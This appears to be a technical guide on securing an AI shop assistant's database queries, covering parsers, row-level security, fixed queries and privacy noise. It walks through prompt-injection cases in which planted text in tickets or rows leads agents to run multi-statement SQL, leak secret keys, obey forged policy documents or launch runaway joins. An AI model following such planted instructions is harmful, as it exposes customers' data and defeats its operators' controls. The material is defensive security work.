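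Even a single statement that starts with `SELECT` can be harmful. It can read private columns, call a function that changes data or reads files on the server, or, in PostgreSQL, create a new table with `SELECT INTO`. Queries that start with `WITH` are usually reads, but they can contain a `DELETE`. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement it describes.

### How several statements defeat a read-only setting

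A database can enforce read-only access itself, which is much safer than searching the query for forbidden words. But the read-only setting works only if the query can't switch it off.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a failure in Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL. The connector used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to call outside tools. For each query, it opened a read-only transaction (a group of commands that the database completes or undoes together), ran the model's SQL and then rolled the transaction back.

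The connector's database library accepted several statements in one query string. The first could end the read-only transaction, and the next would then run with the account's normal write access. The connector's rollback came too late to undo the changes. A chatbot user could therefore delete the tables by getting the model to send such a string.

Anthropic archived the connector in May 2025, but the unpatched package was still downloaded about 21,000 times a week that August. Zed Industries, which maintained its own copy, fixed the flaw by using prepared statements. PostgreSQL accepts only one command in a prepared statement, so it rejects any text that contains more than one. The fix also closes the connection after each query. Otherwise, even an attacker without write access could change a setting, such as the time limit for queries, and disrupt the next user's session on that connection.

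The same flaw appeared in the AI Assistant of pgAdmin 4, a widely used program for managing PostgreSQL. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-12045 Detail*, an attacker could trigger it by planting text in any row or comment that the assistant might read. The developers' first fix accepted only a single statement that started with one of six words, such as SELECT or WITH.

That fix failed within weeks. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-17351* (2026), the program that checked the text treated a backslash before a quotation mark differently from PostgreSQL, so an attacker could make several statements look like one. The developers then tried to use prepared statements, but the database library ignored that option under pgAdmin's default settings. Version 9.17 forced prepared statements on the assistant's own connection, and the database rejected the attack in a test on a live PostgreSQL server.

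The shop should test its own connector the same way, by sending two harmless statements in one call and checking that PostgreSQL itself returns an error, because a setting in the code isn't enough evidence that the call will be rejected.

### Parsing an orders query

A parser turns the query into a tree in which every table, column and function is a separate item. Ordinary code can then compare these items with a list of what the assistant may use. Suppose Maria asks, "Which orders are still on their way?", and the model writes:

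```sql
SELECT order_id, item
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'in transit';
```

The code makes these comparisons:

| Part | In the query | On the shop's list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of statements | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Statement type | SELECT | SELECT | Pass |
| Tables | `orders` | `orders` | Pass |
| Columns | `order_id`, `item`, `status` | `order_id`, `customer_id`, `item`, `status` | Pass |
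| Functions | None | `count`, `min`, `max` | Pass |

Fei and colleagues make a similar comparison for tables, columns and operations in their benchmark, using the parser SQLGlot. They express it as

$$\mathrm{Perm}(Q) \subseteq \Pi,$$

where $\mathrm{Perm}(Q)$ is the set of permissions that the query $Q$ needs and $\Pi$ is the set that the user's role has. Maria's query needs permission to read three columns. `status` counts even though it appears only in the condition, because conditions can reveal a column's contents. Someone who can't display a salary could still ask who earns more than £50,000.

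If planted text leads the model to add email addresses from a `customers` table, the code finds a table that isn't on the list and rejects the query. The assistant can then try again, but the code should limit the number of attempts. Fei and colleagues point out that rejecting a query leaves the user without an answer, even if a permitted query could have provided one.

The code has to check the whole tree. Postgres MCP Pro, another connector, checked function names but missed functions in the FROM clause, where a query normally names its tables. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), attackers could use this gap to read arbitrary files. The safest rule is to reject any part of the tree that the code doesn't recognise. The code should also reject `SELECT *`, which asks for every column, because a developer may later add a private column.

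The pgAdmin case shows why the parser and the database must interpret a query the same way. The shop can reduce the risk of a mismatch by using a parser built for PostgreSQL and sending the database a query rebuilt from the parse tree instead of the model's original text. It should still run the query in a read-only transaction, as a prepared statement, in case the parser misses something.

Maria's query passes every comparison but doesn't filter by her customer number, so it returns Jonas's desk lamp as well as her toaster. Checking the query against a list of tables and columns can't reveal this, because Maria and Jonas are allowed to read the same tables and columns but different rows.

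### LangShield's four parts

Pedro and colleagues built LangShield, a set of four defences for LangChain that act at different points between the question and the answer. One of them limits which rows a query can access.

**Query checking** uses a parser to allow only certain types of statement, such as SELECT. In the researchers' tests, it stopped every attack that tried to change data, and took 0.7 milliseconds on average.

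**Query rewriting** replaces a sensitive table with only those rows that the user may see. In the researchers' example, user 5 asks for an email address, but the model writes `SELECT email FROM users`, which would return everyone's. LangShield changes the query to:

```sql
SELECT email
FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias;
```

The database runs the inner query first, so the outer one can read only user 5's row. For Maria, the shop would replace `orders` with the rows for customer 4471, taking the number from her login, and the query would return only the toaster. Rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average. But the developers must list every sensitive table, and the rewriter must find every mention of those tables, so a rule in the database itself is a stronger way to enforce the same limit.

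**Preloading** puts the user's data into the prompt before the model answers. If Maria has only two orders, the assistant may not need a query. Preloading makes prompts longer and more expensive, so it suits small amounts of data. LangShield still lets the model query the database if the preloaded data isn't enough, so the shop would have to remove the query tool to rule out harmful queries.

**LLM Guard** scans query results for planted instructions before the main model reads them. A small detector checks the results first, and if it finds nothing, a larger model checks them too. This is the only part that addressed stored text meant only to alter an answer. It runs after the query, so it can't undo a harmful query.

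Pedro and colleagues report that the guard detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five, and took an average of 0.43 seconds per check. But the prompts were less varied than one would expect in a set that size, because the researchers had a model expand the analysts' original set. The result also applies only to GPT-3.5 as the guard and to attacks not designed to get past it.

The 99.55% doesn't include honest results, so it provides no information about false alarms. Pedro and colleagues tested these separately on 150 harmless results that GPT-4 had made up, and the guard flagged none. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be about 2%, since

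$$0.98^{150} \approx 0.05.$$

At that rate, the guard would block about 200 of every 10,000 honest results.

The time per check is also uncertain. The researchers report a total of 64.15 seconds for 60 malicious prompts, or about 1.07 seconds each, but their figure of 0.43 seconds would fit 150 checks. Harmless results may take longer to check than malicious ones, because they normally have to pass both models. The shop should therefore measure the delay and the false alarms on its own data before using such a guard.

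### Fixed queries

The strongest option is to stop the model from writing SQL. The developers write a set of queries, and the model only chooses one and supplies the values. This is also the first recommendation that Pedro and colleagues make to developers. For Maria's question, the code could look like this:

```python
QUERIES = {
    "orders_by_status":
        "SELECT order_id, item FROM orders "
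        "WHERE customer_id = $1 AND status = $2",
}
sql = QUERIES[model_choice]    # any other name raises an error
rows = db.fetch(sql, login.customer_id, model_status)
```

The model supplies the command name `orders_by_status` and the value "in transit", and the software takes the customer number, 4471, from Maria's login. Binding works again because the developers wrote the command. If Jonas claims to be Maria, the software still uses the customer number from his own login.

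The model can still choose the wrong query or turn "last month" into the wrong dates. A fixed query that changes data, such as one that cancels an order, needs its own checks because an attacker could get the model to choose it.

The main drawback is that the assistant can answer only the questions the developers planned for. Datadog Security Labs note that businesses often want more open-ended tools for their agents. Most of the shop's customers ask about deliveries, returns and past purchases, so a few dozen fixed queries may be enough for them. Staff who analyse sales need more freedom, so their assistant can write SQL that the parser then checks.

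These should be two separate assistants with separate tools. Bytebase, which sells a competing product, considers the fixed queries in a Google toolkit for connecting agents to databases a real boundary, but warns that a ready-made tool for running any SQL would remove it. An auditor should therefore list every tool the customer assistant can call, including those that came with the connector and that nobody at the shop has used.

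## Binding each query to the rights of the person asking

Maria's query about orders in transit returned Jonas's order for a desk lamp because the database had no information about who was asking. The shop's server logs in to PostgreSQL with one account, `query_role`, and sends every customer's queries through it. That account must be able to read everyone's orders, so any query the model writes can read them too.

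Most web applications share a database account among their users like this. EnterpriseDB's *Application users vs. Row Level Security* (2016) explains that these applications keep their own table of users and reuse a pool of database connections. This works reasonably well while developers write every query, because they can add the customer number themselves, but a model writing the query may leave it out.

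### Carrying the login into the database

The server already has Maria's customer number from her login and must pass it to the database without involving the model. One way is to give each customer their own database role. *Overview of Role System* describes this approach for PostgREST, software that offers a PostgreSQL database as a web service. For each request, PostgREST switches to the logged-in user's role, which database rules can read as `current_user`. A shop with 100,000 customers would need 100,000 roles, which PostgreSQL should be able to handle but few developers want to manage.

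The shop can instead keep the shared account and store the customer number in a session setting, a named value attached to the connection:

```sql
BEGIN READ ONLY;
SELECT set_config('app.customer_id', $1, true);
-- the generated query runs here
ROLLBACK;
```

The server binds `$1` to 4471. The value `true` makes the setting last only for this transaction. Rolling back loses nothing, since a read has no changes to save, and it also undoes any setting the generated query changed.

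Next, the shop reduces what `query_role` can read. Suppose `orders` also has a column called `staff_note`, where colleagues record suspected fraud. The shop can grant access to the other columns only and create a view, which is a saved query that works like a table:

```sql
REVOKE ALL ON shop.orders FROM query_role;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, item, status)
  ON shop.orders TO query_role;

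CREATE VIEW shop.customer_orders
  WITH (security_invoker = true) AS
  SELECT order_id, customer_id, item, status FROM shop.orders;
GRANT SELECT ON shop.customer_orders TO query_role;
```

The column grant keeps the notes private. The view lets developers describe a table to the model without mentioning the notes, and it excludes any column they later add to `orders`. The parser's list of permitted tables must then include `customer_orders` instead of `orders`.

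Last comes the rule for rows:

```sql
ALTER TABLE shop.orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON shop.orders
  FOR SELECT TO query_role
  USING (customer_id =
    NULLIF(current_setting('app.customer_id', true), '')::int);
```

According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database tests this condition on each row before it applies the query's own conditions. Only functions that are guaranteed not to leak information can run before this test. If the server hasn't set a customer number, the condition is never true and the query returns nothing.

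Suppose the model again forgets the customer number:

```sql
SELECT order_id, item FROM customer_orders
WHERE status = 'in transit';
```

The same text now gives Maria and Jonas different results:

| Row in `orders` | When Maria asks (4471) | When Jonas asks (5820) |
|---|---|---|
| 1042, kettle, customer 4471, delivered | Policy allows it, but the status doesn't match | Policy hides it |
| 1043, desk lamp, customer 5820, in transit | Policy hides it | Returned |
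| 1057, toaster, customer 4471, in transit | Returned | Policy hides it |

If Jonas claims to be Maria, the model might add `customer_id = 4471` to the query. He would get an empty result, because the policy hides Maria's rows from him.

Turning on row-level security affects other programs. Any role without its own policy, such as the website's, stops seeing orders unless it is exempt. Other tables remain open until the shop protects them too. Filtering produces no error, so a sales report run under a customer's identity would give a total that was too low.

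### How row rules fail

PostgreSQL never applies row-level security policies to superusers or to roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute, and it normally exempts the table's owner. If the developers created `orders` with the account that the assistant uses, the policy doesn't restrict the assistant's queries. Giving the assistant a separate role that owns no tables fixes this. `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` makes the policies apply to the owner too, but the owner can switch it off.

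Views can also bypass the rules. PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW* explains that, by default, a view reads its tables with the rights and row rules of the view's owner. Without `security_invoker`, a version of `customer_orders` created by the owner of `orders` would show Maria everyone's purchases. Chavez (2026) points out in *Add SECURITY_INVOKER_VIEWS option to CREATE DATABASE* that developers can easily forget this option, available since PostgreSQL 15, when they create a view. Another participant in that discussion suggested listing the views that lack it, which would also help an auditor.

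Pooled connections can keep the previous customer's identity. A pooler such as PgBouncer can lend a connection to one request for a single transaction, then to another request. Suppose the server sets Maria's customer number for the whole database session, and a bug stops Jonas's request from setting his own. If his request gets the same connection, he sees Maria's orders.

PgBouncer's documentation has long listed ordinary `SET` commands as unsupported in this mode. Version 1.26 keeps some settings separate for each client, but according to Pigsty's copy of the documentation, it ignores later changes to settings the server doesn't report, such as the shop's `app.customer_id`. Setting `app.customer_id` for one transaction solves the problem. Afterwards it may contain an empty string instead of no value, as Talpa reported in *set_config with is_local parameter true escapes transaction boundaries*,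 so the policy uses `NULLIF` to treat both as "no customer".

A generated query may also be able to change the identity. `set_config` is an ordinary function, so a `SELECT` can call it and replace 4471 with 5820. EnterpriseDB warns that the session-setting approach "collapses" once users can run arbitrary SQL. The shop's parser would reject the function because it isn't on the list, and the rollback protects later queries. But a single query that got past the parser could change the setting and read Jonas's orders.

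EnterpriseDB's remedy is to sign the value. The server stores the customer number with a timestamp and a signature, and the policy calls a database function that checks them using a secret `query_role` can't read:

```sql
USING (customer_id = app.verified_customer())
```

A forged 5820 now causes an error, but Maria's queries can still read her own signed value, and planted text might get the assistant to reveal it. The value should therefore expire within seconds and include the connection's process number. EnterpriseDB suggests both measures, but its sample code implements neither. It also describes an alternative, a private table that links random identifiers to users. This needs a database write for each session, so it doesn't work on a read-only replica.

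Switching roles, as PostgREST does, has a similar weakness if the generated query can switch roles again. Logging in directly as the customer's role avoids this but requires separate connections for each customer.

Some policies have to consult another table, for example to check whether Maria's brother may see her orders. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that if someone withdraws a permission while a query is running, the query may check the old permission but return the new data. One fix is for the query to lock the row that holds the permission, but this requires permission to update that table, which the assistant's read-only role doesn't have.

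PostgreSQL itself has had flaws in enforcing access rights. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2024-10976* describes how a query planned for one role and reused by another could apply the wrong policy. *CVE-2026-14666* describes a session that could keep using old policies after a role had lost its rights. According to PostgreSQL's list of security flaws, version 18.7 fixed a form of `INSERT` that could read hidden rows. It also fixed more than twenty flaws, each rated 8.8 out of 10, that could let someone with an ordinary database login run code on the server. The shop should install such updates quickly and keep the parser, which blocks much of the unusual SQL that these attacks need.

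An auditor can test for the main faults on a copy of the database, sending the queries directly so that the parser doesn't hide a problem:

| Possible fault | Test | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The role is exempt from row rules | As `query_role`, set `row_security` to `off` and read the permitted columns of `orders` | Rows appear instead of an error |
| A view uses its owner's rights | Set the identity to Maria's and read everything in each view | Jonas's desk lamp appears |
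| A connection keeps an old identity | Limit the pool to one connection, run Maria's request, then send a query with no identity | Any order appears |
| A query can change the identity | As Maria, change `app.customer_id` to 5820 and read the orders in the same transaction | The desk lamp appears |
| A table has no row rules | List every table the role can read and check its row-security setting | The setting is off for a table with customer data |

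The correct outcome of the first test is an error. Setting `row_security = off` leaves the policy in force and makes PostgreSQL report an error whenever a policy would have filtered the result.

### The Supabase connector

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and publishes an MCP connector that lets AI agents work with them. In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated how a message in a support ticket could lead an agent to leak secrets through this connector. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, and Tansive, which makes software for running agents, describe the attack:

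1. The database had tables for support tickets and messages, and another called `integration_tokens`, which held secret keys.
2. The attacker posted a support message with an instruction for the coding assistant Cursor to copy the keys into the same conversation.
3. A developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, so the message entered the model's context.
4. The connector used Supabase's `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security. Cursor could therefore read the keys and post them where the attacker would see them.

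Supabase's response, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), says that no customer had reported such a leak and that row-level security remains "fully enforced". It also acknowledges that the connector had higher privileges in this case. These statements are compatible because PostgreSQL exempts the connector's role from row-level security. A developer who had carefully written policies for every table would therefore still have lost the keys.

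Supabase had already tried adding warnings to query results and using models to detect dangerous content, which it says reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice is never to connect agents to production data. It also recommends approving each tool call by hand, though it expects users to tire of this.

Read-only access would have stopped Cursor from posting the keys in the ticket, but Cursor could still have read them and revealed them some other way. Supabase's current instructions for the connector recommend read-only mode and access to a single project. Both are options in the connector's web address, and a developer who leaves out both gives the agent write access to every project in the account.

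If the connector had used a narrower role with no access to `integration_tokens`, PostgreSQL would have refused the query whatever the message said. When a colleague at the shop asks about recent complaints, the assistant should likewise have access only to complaints, even if the colleague can see much more elsewhere. An attacker could still use planted text to make the assistant misuse the complaints.

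### Asking the model to enforce permissions

The shop could instead describe each person's rights to the model and rely on it to refuse forbidden requests. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), using two collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD. They defined four roles for each of 233 databases, ranging from one with full access to one limited to a few harmless tables, and used ordinary code to determine whether each role had the access needed to answer each question.

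They compared a single model that had to write the query or refuse, two models in sequence where the second checked the first one's query, and models with extra training. Their main measure combines precision $P$, the share of refusals that were correct, with recall $R$, the share of forbidden requests that the system refused:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With GPT-4o-mini and no worked examples, adding the second model raised the score from 0.797 to 0.877 on Spider and from 0.701 to 0.852 on BIRD. After extra training, Mistral-7B scored 0.933 on Spider, the dataset it had trained on, but only 0.663 on BIRD.

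Longer access rules made the two-model system much less reliable on BIRD:

| Average length of the rules | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | Reported leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 characters | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.904 | 5.5% |
| 8,000 characters | 67.5% | 94.3% | 0.787 | 17.3% |
| 22,700 characters | 53.4% | 97.4% | 0.690 | 33.0% |

Klisura and colleagues define leakage as the share of forbidden queries that the system allowed. That definition doesn't fit the recall figures, since a system that refuses 97.4% of forbidden queries allows only 2.6%. One of the columns must measure something else, possibly how often the system refused permitted queries. Even on the more favourable reading, 26 of every 1,000 forbidden queries would get through.

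Surrounding software could easily mishandle some of these mistakes. Smaller models sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the query anyway. Others allowed a forbidden column because the role had access to the rest of the table.

All the models are small or old by now, and current ones would probably do better. But the 2026 role-based benchmark by Fei and colleagues also found frequent violations, and neither study gives a reason to prefer a model to a database rule. Klisura and colleagues needed ordinary code to determine the correct answers, and similar code could have enforced the rules. Their questions weren't written as attacks. The roles differed in which tables and columns they could access, not which rows, so the study doesn't test whether a model would keep Jonas's orders from Maria.

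### Row rules, rewriting or separate copies

Besides row rules, the shop could limit a query's data with a rewriter like LangShield's, which replaces a table with the rows one user may see. The shop could also give the assistant a separate copy of the data it needs.

| Method | Strength | Effort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row rules | Apply to every query from a role that isn't exempt | A policy for each table and a reliable way to pass the identity | Usually fast if the rule compares one indexed column; slower if it searches other tables |
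| Query rewriting | Depends on finding every mention of a protected table | A list of tables, and updates when the SQL dialect changes | Adds a parsing step to each query, and the database still has to filter the rows |
| Separate copies | Queries can't return data that isn't in the copy | Copying jobs, extra storage and a way to carry over deletions | Fast to query, but the data may be out of date |

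The shop's customer assistant needs current orders, so row rules suit it best. Adela (2025) warns in *Postgres Row-Level Security Footguns* that mistakes in these rules can badly slow a database or expose data even though tests look normal. The shop should time its common queries with a realistic number of orders. Its policy looks only at the current row, as PostgreSQL recommends.

A nightly copy of the database without names, addresses or staff notes would suit colleagues who analyse sales, since yesterday's figures are usually good enough. Rewriting queries is most useful with databases without row-level access rules, such as SQLite.

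### Changes need their own controls

The database role used to answer questions should have no permission to change anything. When Maria cancels an order, the software should use a different role and a command that the developers wrote. A row rule can limit her to her own orders, but it can't easily check whether a cancellation makes sense. If the model could write its own `UPDATE`, it might mark her toaster as refunded, and the rule would allow this because the row is hers.

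In a PostgreSQL policy, the `USING` condition determines which existing rows a command can touch, and `WITH CHECK` determines what the new row may contain. If the assistant is acting for Maria, an attempt to move her order to Jonas's account would fail with an error. An attempt to change Jonas's own row would change zero rows without raising an error, so the software has to check the row count before the assistant confirms the change.

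Row rules don't apply to `TRUNCATE`, which empties a whole table, so no assistant's role should have permission to use it. They don't apply to checks for duplicates either. If the assistant can insert an order with a number of its choice, an error may reveal that somebody else's order already has that number.

For larger changes, a colleague should approve the effect of the command as well as its wording. If an employee asks the assistant to cancel every unsent order for a faulty kettle, the software can run the command inside a transaction, list the affected orders and roll the transaction back. After a colleague approves the list, the software runs the command again and commits only if it affects the same orders, at the same versions. Keeping the first transaction open during the approval would be simpler but would block other changes to those orders.

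Limits catch some mistakes that people miss. A customer's cancellation should change exactly one order, and the software should roll back the change if it affects any other number of orders. A time limit stops a bad command from locking the table for long. In November 2025, the connection pooler PgBouncer added a time limit for whole transactions that administrators can set for each database user. A generated query can't extend this limit by changing a database setting, because PgBouncer enforces it.

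Backups are the last resort, and row rules can make them incomplete without anyone noticing. If a policy applies to the backup program's role, the program might save only some of the orders. The PostgreSQL documentation therefore recommends setting `row_security` to `off` for backups, so that the program stops with an error instead of leaving rows out. The assistant's accounts should have no access to the backups, and the shop should regularly practise restoring one.

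To repair a few bad changes without restoring the whole database, the shop needs a log that records the old and new values for each change and which customer or colleague asked for it. Neither the log nor the backup can bring back a refund the bank has already paid, so the shop has to check the £50 limit and get the colleague's approval before the payment.

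## Controlling what query results reveal, cost and carry back

Row rules keep Jonas's orders out of Maria's answers, but a query that passes every permission check can still cause harm. Several permitted totals can together reveal one person's data, a valid query can overload the database, and text in a result can mislead the model and then be saved to memory.

### Tests on six data agents

In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang and colleagues tested all of these risks on six data agents, which are assistants that write queries and code to analyse a database. Four were open-source (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA), and two were commercial services (Databricks Genie Code and the conversational agent in Google's BigQuery).

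The researchers devised 14 attack techniques and had a model turn each into 25 attacks, using five templates on five databases. They ran all 350 attacks on every system except BigQuery, which got 275 because it accepts only SQL. Repeating the attacks on DB-GPT with three other models brought the total to 3,075 tests.

What counted as success depended on the attacker's goal:

- **Hijacking** succeeded if it had any unauthorised effect, even in a single response.
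- **Misleading** succeeded if the agent's answer was within 10% of the number the attacker wanted.
- **Draining** succeeded if the request used more than five times the tokens or time of a normal task on the same database.

These are the success rates for every technique except policy forgetting:

| Goal | Technique | Databricks | BigQuery | Open-source systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | SQL planted in the data | 0% | 24% | 0–48% |
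| Hijack | Program code planted in the data | 0% | Not tested | 16–68% |
| Hijack | Forged claim to wider access | 0% | 0% | 24–56% |
| Hijack | Attacker combines several permitted answers | 0% | 12% | 8–44% |
| Hijack | Agent combines permitted answers itself | 4% | 12% | 20–40% |
| Mislead | False fact in a database field | 24% | 8% | 0–40% |
| Mislead | False content converted from an uploaded file | 44% | Not tested | 8–76% |
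| Mislead | Document that contradicts the database | 80% | 84% | 0–100% |
| Mislead | Forged policy document | 80% | 88% | 8–68% |
| Drain | One very expensive query | 24% | 12% | 4–60% |
| Drain | Checking one result in two systems | 40% | Not tested | 12–20% |
| Drain | Many unpromising lines of inquiry | 76% | 16% | 4–68% |
| Drain | Repetitive searching | 80% | 0% | 0–56% |

Databricks blocked 149 of 150 hijacking attempts, but attacks using misleading documents succeeded against it four times out of five. A system can enforce its access rules well and still use false information from a document. The lowest figures among open-source systems mostly come from DataInterpreter, which often failed to connect to the database.

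Changing the model behind DB-GPT changed how often each attack succeeded, but no model stopped them all. Averaged over all 14 techniques, the success rate was 36% with DeepSeek V3.2 and 17–18% with the other three models. Documents that contradicted the database succeeded in 52% of tests with DeepSeek, compared with 8–12% with the others. But forged policies worked more often with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (44%) than with DeepSeek (36%), and planted SQL worked twice as often with GPT-5.2 (48%) as with DeepSeek (24%).

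The percentages are rough, since each comes from 25 tests built on only five templates. The 10% threshold could also count an honest answer as a successful attack if the attacker's number was close to the truth. Tightening it to 1% left DeepAnalyze at 100% for contradictory documents but cut LAMBDA from 16% to 4%.

The researchers measured severity using execution traces and token counts. They couldn't see these for the commercial services, so they report only whether attacks succeeded, which makes the draining results harder to compare. They also gave BigQuery the misleading documents as plain text, so its success rates of 84% and 88% apply only to documents that have already reached the model. The study recommends defences but doesn't test them.

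### How two totals reveal one person

Wang and colleagues give an example from a tax database whose users may see totals but not individual records. The North region has only one taxpayer. With invented figures, the attack looks like this:

| Question | Taxpayers covered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total tax in all regions | 1,000 | £6,200,000 |
| Total tax in all regions except North | 999 | £6,191,350 |
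| Difference | 1 | £8,650 |

Two queries that each follow the rules can together reveal that the one taxpayer in North paid £8,650, if someone subtracts one result from the other. This is called a differencing attack. A single report could reveal the same figure if it listed the grand total and the total for every region except North.

This risk affects the shop's assistant for colleagues who analyse sales. If Maria is the only customer in her delivery region, a colleague could learn what she spent by subtracting one total from another. This could happen by accident, because an agent asked why sales fell in that region may run both queries itself. The customer assistant isn't exposed, because row rules let Maria total only her own orders.

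**Minimum group sizes** don't stop the attack. A database that requires at least 50 people in each result would reject a direct question about North but answer both questions in the table, which cover 1,000 and 999 people. AWS's *Considerations and limitations*, written for a service that lets companies analyse each other's data, gives a similar example with salaries and warns that a minimum for each query doesn't address it. The service also doesn't enforce the minimum on a simple count over a single database table.

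The minimum group size also removes detail that honest analysts need. Snowflake, a cloud database company, merges groups below it into a remainder. In an example from Snowflake's *Aggregation policies*, a query for the average height of mountains in three US states returns one figure for New Hampshire and a combined one for Vermont and Massachusetts. The policy also blocks some useful queries, such as those with window functions, which analysts use for running totals.

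**Query budgets** limit how many people an attacker can expose. The attack on North needs two queries. With a budget of 20, someone who can exclude one taxpayer at a time could expose 19 people, with one query for the total and one for each person. AWS recommends budgets as a defense against bulk attacks. Honest analysts may also run out of queries, particularly if their agent uses several to answer one question.

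A stricter approach is to **compare each result with earlier ones**. Google's *Difference checks* describes this for Ads Data Hub, where advertisers analyse how their campaigns performed. If one result covers 400 users and a later one covers 401, the system removes the later row. This check would probably also catch the subtraction for North. But honest analysts can lose rows when they repeat a query after the data has changed, and Google advises them not to run several queries that include today's data. Google now calls the method a legacy alternative to adding noise.

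Comparing results also requires a record of past queries, and two people can get around the comparison by each asking one question. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015) identifies both problems and traces research on such attacks to 1979. If the shop compares results across all colleagues to prevent this, one person's report may block another's.

### Adding noise to the answers

**Differential privacy** adds random noise so that an answer reveals little about whether any one person is in the data. In its basic form, a method $M$ satisfies the definition if, for any two databases $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person, and any set of possible answers $S$,

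$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy but requires more noise. Before adding noise to a total, the system limits how much each person can contribute to it. Suppose it caps each taxpayer's contribution at £10,000, which is above what anyone in the example paid, and sets $\varepsilon$ to 1. The standard method is then to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $10{,}000/\varepsilon$, which has a standard deviation of about £14,000.

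That is 0.2% of the £6.2 million total, so the honest analyst loses little accuracy. But when the attacker subtracts one noisy answer from the other, the two errors combine to a standard deviation of £20,000, which hides the £8,650. The same noise makes answers about small groups much less useful. For a region with 20 taxpayers who paid £124,000 between them, the typical error would be about 11%.

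Noise needs to be combined with a privacy budget because an attacker can repeat a question and average the noise away. If the attacker asked both questions 100 times and got fresh noise each time, the error in the difference would fall from £20,000 to £2,000. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) combines averaging with differencing to reconstruct a whole distribution. To limit averaging, Snowflake adds up the privacy loss from each user's queries and rejects further queries when the budget runs out. The budget refreshes after a set period, so an attacker can continue later.

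Examples in Google Cloud's *differential privacy* show that a BigQuery query can specify $\varepsilon$. A model that writes the query could choose a value that gives almost no protection, or leave out the privacy clause. The shop can instead set a minimum group size or privacy budget on a view. According to Google Cloud's *Restrict data access using analysis rules*, everyone who queries the view must then obey that rule. The analysts' agent should have access only to the view, not to the table behind it.

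Google Cloud warns that private queries run more slowly and that automatic caps can distort totals from small datasets. Some systems combine noise with a minimum group size. Google's Ads Data Hub requires about 20 users per row when it adds noise, compared with about 50 when it uses difference checks, according to *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub*. In that document's example, noise changes one count from 99 to 98 and another from 142 to 182.

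| Control | Does it protect the taxpayer in North? | Cost to an honest analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group size | No | Small groups disappear or merge |
| Limit on the number of queries | No, but it limits how many people an attacker can expose | Work stops when the budget runs out |
| Comparison with earlier results | Usually, unless people cooperate | Rows disappear unpredictably |
| Differential privacy with a budget | Yes, within the chosen limit | Answers are inexact, especially for small groups, and the budget can run out |

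Agents make privacy budgets harder to manage. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, describes accounting for privacy loss across a whole session as an open problem. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) shows that answers from several agents can reveal a secret when combined, even if no single agent holds all of it. Agents that tried to anticipate an attacker's goals leaked less but became less useful. Letting the agents consult each other before answering gave a better balance between secrecy and usefulness. The shop should at least keep one budget per colleague and count every agent's queries against it.

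A simpler measure may be enough for a shop whose analysts are trusted colleagues. The nightly copy for sales analysis can permanently merge Maria's delivery region with a neighbouring one, so that no choice of regions can isolate her. The shop also has to make dates and products less specific, or a colleague could use those to single her out. If outsiders will query the data, differential privacy is worth the added complexity.

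### Limiting what a query can cost

Wang and colleagues found the clearest example of a runaway query in LAMBDA. An attack led the agent to join two tables of 13.8 million rows each without a condition to match them, which pairs every row in one table with every row in the other:

$$13{,}800{,}000^2 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{14}.$$

Processing the pairs would take about 53 hours, even at a billion pairs a second. LAMBDA couldn't cancel an individual query, so the agent stopped responding for 30 minutes, the limit the researchers had set for a test. Eight of the 25 attacks on LAMBDA that used resource-intensive queries exceeded that limit.

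An ordinary question can have the same effect. If a colleague asks the agent to compare every customer with every similar customer, it may write this kind of join without any attacker being involved. In PostgreSQL, the shop can set limits around the generated query:

```sql
BEGIN READ ONLY;
SET LOCAL statement_timeout = '5s';
SELECT * FROM (
  -- the generated query runs here
) AS answer
LIMIT 201;
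ROLLBACK;
```

The time limit would have stopped LAMBDA's join after five seconds. The database or connection pooler has to enforce it, because an agent waiting for a reply can't stop the query. Because SQLite runs inside the application, the shop should run each SQLite query in a separate process that it can kill. A legitimate year-end report may take longer than five seconds, so the analysts' assistant needs a higher limit. It should also use the nightly copy, where a slow query can't delay customers' orders.

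The row limit keeps a long result from filling the model's context, but it wouldn't have protected LAMBDA, because a query that counts the pairs makes the database do all the work and then returns a single row. The shop can fetch 201 rows, show the model 200, and use the last only to detect that there are more. The software should then report that the list is incomplete, or the model may conclude that there are exactly 200 orders.

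PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command estimates how much work a query will take without running it, unless the command includes `ANALYZE`. An estimate of trillions of rows would have been enough to reject LAMBDA's join. But estimates can be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a query take orders of magnitude more work by adding a few very common values to a join column, so the shop also needs the time limit.

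The agent can also use the estimate to choose a cheaper query. *BAP-SQL* (2026) gives the model the estimate before the query runs, while separate software enforces the limit. The cheaper query may answer a slightly different question, so if the assistant analyses one month instead of a year, it should say so in its answer.

Limits on single queries don't stop an agent from repeatedly running queries that each use few resources. Suppose a colleague asks an agent to calculate a defect rate in both SQL and Python. For 37 faulty kettles out of 1,000, SQL may return 0 because it drops the fraction when dividing whole numbers, while Python returns 0.037. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent can keep trying to reconcile such results.

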